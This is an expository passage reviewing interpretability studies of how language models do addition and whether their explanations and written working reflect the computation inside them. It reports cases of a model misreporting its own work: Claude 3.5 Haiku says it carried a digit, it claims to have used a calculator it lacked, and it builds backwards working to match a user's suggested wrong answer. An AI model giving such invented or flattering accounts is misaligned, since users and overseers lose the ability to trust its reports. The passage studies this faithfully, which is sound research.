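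Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, whose units they call features, to stand in for the neuron layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. Their largest network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

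The researchers then draw what they call an attribution graph. They start from the token the model produced and work backwards, calculating how much each earlier feature contributed to each later one:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and one with an activity of 1 and a connection of −0.1 contributes −0.1. The later feature receives 0.5 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The researchers discard the features that matter least, group similar ones by hand and label the groups. Because the graph describes the stand-in network, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing the activity of some features and seeing what the model does.

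### The circuit for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what its addition features respond to. They then traced how it adds 36 and 59. They describe two pathways that run in parallel, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that computes its last digit.

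| What the features respond to | Size pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Both numbers together | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| The sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues divide the size pathway into a low-precision and a moderate-precision path, so they count three paths in all. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes two.

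The features in the middle row act like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum that comes to 5, directly from the two numbers. Let f be the input it receives from the first number and g the input from the second, with the threshold set at zero. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

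f(1) + g(4) > 0  
f(2) + g(3) > 0

Adding these together and rearranging gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, with features for particular combinations such as 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have memorised the same single-digit facts.

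The size pathway starts from roughly 36 and roughly 60 rather than from the digits 3 and 5, so its estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9 = 15. The last-digit pathway can therefore discard that ten, and neither pathway needs to carry.

### Why the errors should be errors of ten

An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Estimates of 89 and 101 would wrongly give 85 and 105.

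Forgetting a carry also gives 85, but that mistake can only make the answer too small, and it can't happen on 32 + 53, which has no carry. A poor estimate can make the answer to either sum too small or too large.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked at such errors in GPT-J, an older open model. GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong. More than half of its wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were exactly ten too small and 27.9% were exactly ten too large. If GPT-J had been dropping carries, the answers that were ten too small should have come disproportionately from sums with large units digits. A statistical test found no reliable sign of this.

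Kantamneni and Tegmark instead trace the errors to the last stage of the computation. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the right answer is 95. The scores also tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too small than too large. One would expect these errors from a model that gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not make the same mistakes, though.

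### Changing the features

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set the activity of one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value. Doing this to the features for a number ending in 6 reduced activity along the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly unchanged. Doing it to the features for the approximate size of the two numbers reduced the activity of the features for a sum near 92 and left the last-digit pathway mostly unchanged. The two pathways therefore seem to be largely separate in the model itself, not only in the graph.

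Removing features also changed the model's answers. Without the features for a number ending in 6, it confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get a last digit of 8. By the same logic, removing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers.

Another problem with the answer 98 is that if the model had chosen the number ending in 8 that was closest to 92, it would have answered 88. But "near 92" is the researchers' label for features that respond to a range of sums, and the moderate-precision path also helps determine the answer's size. The explanation based on an estimate and a last digit describes how the model divides the work, but it is too simple to predict every answer.

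Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. The model evidently uses this feature wherever it needs to add a 6 and a 9, so the graph for 36 + 59 is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one prompt.

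### The model's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the answer in one word. After it produced 95, they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

| Step in the reply | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | Features for a 6 and a 9, leading to a last digit of 5 |
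| Carry the 1 | No such step |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No such step; the size comes from an estimate near 92 |

The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as in the bare sum, from the inputs through to the result. The model's explanation is therefore about a calculation they had traced. The question could not have changed that calculation, because the model had already produced 95 and later text cannot affect an earlier forward pass. In Smith-Chant and LeFevre's study, by contrast, the less fluent adults calculated differently when they had to report their strategies.

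The reply is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9, although the graph shows only the resulting 5 and not the 15. An accurate report might have been "it's about 92, and 6 plus 9 ends in 5". That is easy to put into words, so a lack of suitable language can't explain the reply's errors.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people commonly describe the school method, but learned to add because training adjusted its connections to make the right answers more likely. The resulting method did not have to resemble anything people had written down, so the explanation would not necessarily match it. Anthropic adds that the model had to work out how to add without any hints from the text.

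An outsider would probably have guessed the same explanation, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test the reply gives no sign that the model had special information about its own calculation. But the researchers traced how the model produced its answer, not how it produced its explanation. A graph that started from the word "carried" might show whether the features behind the 95 influenced the reply. Attention layers can pass information from earlier positions to later ones, so such an influence is possible in principle. The researchers' own explanation is plausible, but a single false reply cannot establish it.

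### How far one traced sum can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present the successes. Their stand-in network only approximates the original's activity. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 21.7% after adjusting for the size of the activity. The graphs include these errors as separate items that nobody can interpret. The researchers also take the attention layers' behaviour as given, so the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why.

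These gaps matter more for the claim that the model did not carry than for the claim that it used an estimate and a last digit. The experiments that changed the features support the two pathways directly. A carrying step could still exist in activity that the features fail to capture, or among the features that the researchers discarded as unimportant. But it would have to play a minor part, because the pathways they found account for the answer without it.

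Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections among features across all 10,000 sums, not just this one, and found the same arrangement. Features for the numbers lead to features for combinations, which lead to features for sums. A smaller 18-layer model had a similar structure. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers. The explanation, though, comes from one short conversation with one model, and a different question might have produced a different reply.

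### Heuristics, circles and remainders

The idea that models add by combining partial clues is older than the work on Claude. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons of four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, and found many that act as simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different properties of the numbers. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

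About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of Llama3-8B's correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type. They switched off one type at a time and retested problems that the model had solved. On problems to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules supported the same number. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that applied to a problem.

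The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant rules, on average, than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the correct number less support. This resembles a case where an estimate and a last digit lead to different answers. However, Nikankin and colleagues identified the rules by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may see their own concepts in a network that works with different ones. The rules that appear separate might have a more orderly structure underneath.

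Kantamneni and Tegmark propose such a structure. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. In their formula, the code for a number a contains

a, cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where T is how far one can count before returning to the same point on the circle. The circle for T = 10 is like a clock face with ten hours. Each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 is at 324. Adding the numbers means adding the angles:

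216° + 324° = 540° = 360° + 180°

A turn of 180 degrees points to 5. The full turn of 360 degrees corresponds to the ten that a child would carry, and it does not change the position on the circle. On the circle for T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees, 59 is at 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 degrees points to 95.

The circle for 100 would be enough for this sum if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that small errors matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark illustrated the problem by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's codes for the numbers from 0 to 99. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right. They suggest that the smaller circles protect the model from such errors.

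Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number in a sum, then put back the internal code for the original number and measured how far the score of the original answer recovered. At the layer where each worked best, the helix alone restored about 86% as much as the full code did. This is good evidence that the helix contains most of what the model needs to add. But they could not find the exact operation that combines two angles, and their account of the answer fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J. They think Llama may use additional methods.

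*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes how one part of Llama 3.1 8B adds using several circles in parallel. Each circle represents only the sum's remainder after division by a particular number. For 36 + 59, the circle for 2 indicates an odd number, the circle for 5 a multiple of 5, and the circle for 10 a number ending in 5. All three results also fit 85 and 105. Only the circle for 100 distinguishes 95 from those answers, and Goodfire suspects that large circles are imprecise. If so, Llama, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes the last digit exactly and the sum's size less exactly.

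Llama uses the same part of the network to add months. To find what month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the result around the circles, the model named a different month. But to do this they had to push the activity to many times its natural size, and they describe their account as incomplete.

### Evidence of a more orderly sequence

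*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) describes a process that looks more like working through steps. Yan trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read specific information from each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across successive layers, the probes could detect first the form of the problem, then the carries and the sum, and then the separate digits of the answer. The correct answer became the model's top prediction only in the last third of the layers, most often in layer 30.

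The probes for carries and for the sum both reached almost perfect accuracy at around layer 19. If the model had followed the school method, the carries should have become readable before the digits that depend on them. However, the sum probe only had to distinguish ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which it could do from the last digit alone. This is easier than finding the whole sum, so the order in which the probes succeeded may partly reflect how hard each task was.

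A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The two numbers in 36 + 59 determine whether the sum needs a carry, so a probe may be able to decode this from any network that represents the numbers in enough detail. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and cannot show that the model carries. The results are equally compatible with a model that carries and one that estimates the size of the answer and finds the last digit separately.

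### Small networks that do carry

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn the school method. Yan cites 2024 work in which Jorrit Kruthoff found that a small transformer with two layers had learned to add digits column by column and handle the carries. The difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku's method and its explanation is therefore not an unavoidable result of the architecture.

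The way a model receives numbers may help to explain why larger models add differently. The school method needs separate digits, but Llama3-8B and GPT-J receive a number such as 36 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models that receive one digit at a time might add differently. Training probably matters too. A network trained only to add can use all its capacity for one exact procedure, while a general model has to use the same connections to predict dates, prices and page numbers, where an approximate answer is often useful.

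If a network carried when adding and had also learned to write "I carried the one", its report would be true even if it had copied the sentence from a textbook. Kruthoff's network had learned only to add, so it could not give any report.

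## Tests of whether a model's account tracks its computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 came after its answer, so it is the counterpart of a retrospective report. Models can also write out their working before they answer. This chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, but it has a different role.

A language model reads everything it has written so far each time it produces a token. If it writes "4 + 7 = 11, carry 1", the forward pass that produces the tens digit can take the 1 from the text instead of working it out. The written carry is then part of the calculation, like the small 1 a child writes above the tens column. Psychologists worry that asking for a report will change how a person solves the problem, but a chain of thought is usually meant to change how the model solves it.

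An explanation given after a calculation is accurate if it matches how the model did the calculation. Working written during the calculation can accurately show how the model used a result without showing how it found that result. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then uses the written 1 to get the tens digit, it has carried the 1 in its written working, but it may have found the 15 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

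### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced three sets of written steps. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. Its steps used the square root of 64, and the researchers found features that computed that root, so the text matched the calculation.

In the other two cases, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and concluded that it had guessed. They add that their method could have missed something, such as a tendency to guess values near 1 or −1, where cosines most often fall.

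The other time, the prompt included a person's claim that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. A reader who checked only that the steps led to the answer would have found nothing wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the backward step by suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the working in the cosine problem ended at whatever number the person had suggested, while in the square-root problem the model always reached the right answer. Kirk and Ashcraft had also used hints to test reports, but unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they had no record of what their participants were doing. However, Lindsey and colleagues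 knew what to look for, and three selected examples can't show how often models invent their working.

### Carries on the page and carries inside the model

Addition suits this research because the digits determine the correct carry in every column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The earliest, the SFT checkpoint, had learned by imitating example answers. The final checkpoint had also learned from preferences between answers and from rewards for answers that a program could check.

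Dalton first compared answers with and without written working, much as psychologists compare people who report their strategies with a silent group. Written working raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The SFT checkpoint's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, but this could have been due to chance. Dalton could not establish that the two improvements differed. These figures cover only problems on which the model finished both responses. The final checkpoint sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer, especially on six-digit sums.

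Dalton trained classifiers to predict carries from the model's internal activity. Just before the model began to write, they correctly identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the SFT checkpoint and 74% in the final one, averaged over all layers. Always choosing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the working, accuracy was only 57% and 61% respectively. The activity contained some information about carries, but far less than Yan found with classifiers in a different model.

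To find out whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to change it. Take these two sums:

1,234 + 2,347 = 3,581 (4 + 7 = 11, so 1 goes to the tens)  
4,120 + 3,251 = 7,371 (0 + 1 = 1, so nothing goes to the tens)

If a researcher could transfer only the missing carry from the second sum to the first, only the tens digit of the model's answer should change, giving 3,571, which is wrong for both sums. Dalton trained a procedure to find the part of the activity that would have this effect when swapped between such pairs, then tested it on 64 new pairs. The SFT checkpoint gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) and the final checkpoint for eight (12.5%). Copying the activity of the eight tokens before the relevant column never produced the predicted answer.

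These failures make the classifiers' success weak evidence of carrying, but they don't show that the model adds without carrying. It might spread the carry over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed, or it could still read the original digits in the problem and work out the carry again.

The written carries were easier to test. Dalton stopped later tokens from attending to chosen statements in the model's working. With the rest of the text fixed, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more in the final checkpoint than in the SFT checkpoint. Further training seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it had written about carries.

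When the model could write its own continuation, blocking only the statement that used a carry did no more damage than blocking a random one, presumably because the model could recover the carry from the statement before it. Blocking both statements disrupted the final checkpoint more than blocking a random pair did. The SFT checkpoint showed a similar but uncertain effect, and Dalton did not establish a difference between the two checkpoints. Other digits also changed, so losing the carry was not the only cause of the disruption. Blocking attention to a statement cuts later tokens off from the model's internal activity at that point as well as from the words.

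Replaying whole pieces of written working gives clearer evidence that the words affect the answer. The test used ten problems that both checkpoints could solve without working, but on which the SFT checkpoint had written working that led to a wrong answer. Given that faulty working, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the final checkpoint did so on seven.

Dalton's experiments therefore support the claim that written working can influence the answer. The text must do this to be part of the calculation, but it can do so without being a faithful account. The model may copy a total from the text or use the text to check an answer it already has, and Dalton leaves both possibilities open. The working may also omit something that influenced the answer, such as a hint.

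### What the question gives away

When the units digits in an addition problem total ten or more, anyone who sees the problem can guess that a model will say it carried. Researchers can make Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders stricter for models by building a predictor that sees only the input.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two earlier experiments that seemed to show that models know their own internal states. In one, from 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activity each sentence produced inside a model. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model succeeded, apparently by using knowledge of its own activity.

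The sentences described actions that were or were not ethical violations, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". A model could therefore learn the labels from the sentences' meaning. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by a pattern of activity unrelated to that meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, which defined the groups differently, simple classifiers that saw only the initial codes for the words did at least as well as the model.

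In the other experiment, published in 2026, a model's prompt contained a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, which contradicted a fact the model had learned. The model had to predict how strongly its own activity favoured the learned fact. Llama 3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

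Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which researchers add a pattern of activity to a model and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The model can't infer the injection from the text, but it might detect something unusual without identifying the change as internal. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activity unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection on these trials too. Even when they could answer that the prompt was responsible, the models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

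Singh and colleagues argue that a convincing test of a model's self-knowledge must meet two conditions, though they do not conclude that models lack self-knowledge. The report has to depend on something that the input does not reveal, and it has to come from a representation of the model's own state rather than from a direct link between that state and certain words. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passed a threshold would report reliably, but it would not be monitoring itself in their sense. Psychologists testing reports of arithmetic strategies rarely set such strict conditions. For their purposes, a report that reliably matched the strategy used would be useful even if it came from a direct link.

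Another possible control is to compare a model's account of itself with other models' accounts of it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things about their own responses, such as a particular word, without writing the response first. On average, models predicted their own responses better than other models did. This is some evidence of privileged access, but it concerns what a model will write, not how it calculates. A model can predict its own answer to 36 + 59 by adding the numbers in its usual way, and still describe that method wrongly. Naphade and colleagues left models' knowledge of their internal mechanisms to later research.

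### When a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two properties of a good report. A report is faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. If a model carries digits when it adds, but says so only because textbooks describe addition that way, its report is faithful but not grounded. Atkinson et al. call a report introspection only if it has both properties.

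To test for grounding, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, so the model could not guess the weights from common sense. The training data showed which options the characters chose, but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which they had never trained it to do.

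The model learned to choose according to the intended weights before it could accurately describe the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated .82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights correlated only about .25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were .92 and .83.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful member. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing (d) and for reporting (r), and compared the two lists:

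similarity = (d · r) / (|d| × |r|)

With three parts, the lists (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9, because the same part dominates both. The lists (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have a similarity of 0.1. The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. In another experiment, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed only an eighth to a twelfth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect, which supports the idea that their choices and reports had a common source.

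The scores overlapped, so the method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones. A faithful model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose report is accurate but does not depend on the activity it describes. For 36 + 59, the same criterion would require the word "carried" to depend on the activity that produced 95. The models in their study also described lasting preferences in a separate conversation, which is closer to asking people how they generally add than how they got their last answer. Psychologists trust answers to the general question less.

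### Why the length of the working is not a response time

Response times were the main independent check on people's reports, but a single forward pass offers nothing comparable. A model that answers in one pass uses the same layers for an easy sum like 3 + 2 as for a harder one like 7 + 8, so it does the same amount of computation for both. Researchers can look for the layer at which the answer first becomes readable, but which layer they find depends on how they try to read it.

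Models that write a chain of thought vary in how much they compute, because each extra token takes another pass through the model. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a model's chain of thought predicted people's response times, both within and across kinds of problem. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), a short summary of the research, lists arithmetic among the tasks.

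*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared the amount of working models produced with the response times of 120 people on 160 problems, which involved choosing the better explanation for two events. Arthur removed the effect of problem length because longer problems take longer to read. The remaining correlations ranged from .23 to .55 for seven reasoning models. The correlation was .20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, and .33 for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Even the highest correlation leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

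The length of a model's working is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 multiplied each pair of numbers several times. With numbers of up to six digits, it was always right, however long its working was. Arthur does not claim that people and models use the same method, and a correlation with human times would not show that they do, since two different procedures can both take longer on harder problems.

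Chain-of-thought length has a more basic flaw as a check on a model's report, because it counts the words in the report itself. Response times, by contrast, are measured separately from what a person says afterwards. A model that writes out a carry will produce longer working than one that doesn't, whether or not the carry influenced its answer. Sorting the lengths by the method described, as Siegler sorted children's response times, would therefore mostly compare the text with itself.

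### A trial-by-trial test for sums

A better test would ask the model for a report after each answer, as the human test does, but check it by intervening on the model's activity instead of measuring response times. The main difficulty is getting the model's method to vary. Children switch methods on the same sum, but a model given identical text performs essentially the same calculation every time, because randomness normally affects only the choice of a token from the final scores.

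Researchers could train a model to add in two ways, by carrying and by combining an estimate with a last digit, and find a pattern of activity that switches between them. They would give it 36 + 59 many times, setting the switch at random, and ask after each answer how it got there. To confirm which method the model used, they could rerun the same trial with the carry turned off, which psychologists can't do with a person. The answer should change to 85 if the model was carrying and stay the same if it was estimating.

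The reports could still match the method for the wrong reasons, so the experiment would need several controls.

| Why a report might match without tracking the calculation | Control |
|---|---|
| The sum suggests the method | Use the same sum and wording with both methods |
| A wrong answer reveals the method | Keep only trials on which the model answers 95 |
| The switch itself prompts certain words | Apply it only while the model produces the answer, and include equally large changes that leave the method alone |
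| The model favours a particular option | Shuffle the options |

Holding the problem fixed matters because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model carries on 90% of trials. One version reports its method correctly 90% of the time, whichever method it used. Another outputs "I carried" on 90% of trials, regardless of what it did. The first version's reports are correct on 90% of trials and the second's on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which may look nearly as good. But on trials where the model did not carry, the first version outputs "I carried" 10% of the time and the second 90%.

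Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that part of this design is workable. They changed a model's activity at one of ten positions, or not at all, and asked it to name the position. The text stayed identical, so it could not have given the answer away. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not take clues from its own writing. Three models named the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of the altered trials; guessing among the positions would give 10%. The researchers selected the changes that models located best, so these figures probably overstate the models' ability.

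Noticing an artificial disturbance is different from knowing how one added two numbers. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied how a model adds, asked it to report its method for each sum, and checked whether the reports matched the method used. A null result would be hard to interpret, because a model trained to add in two ways might never have learned words for the difference. Researchers could teach it to name the methods on some sums and test it on others, but they would have to check that it hadn't just learned to associate each name with whatever switches it between methods.
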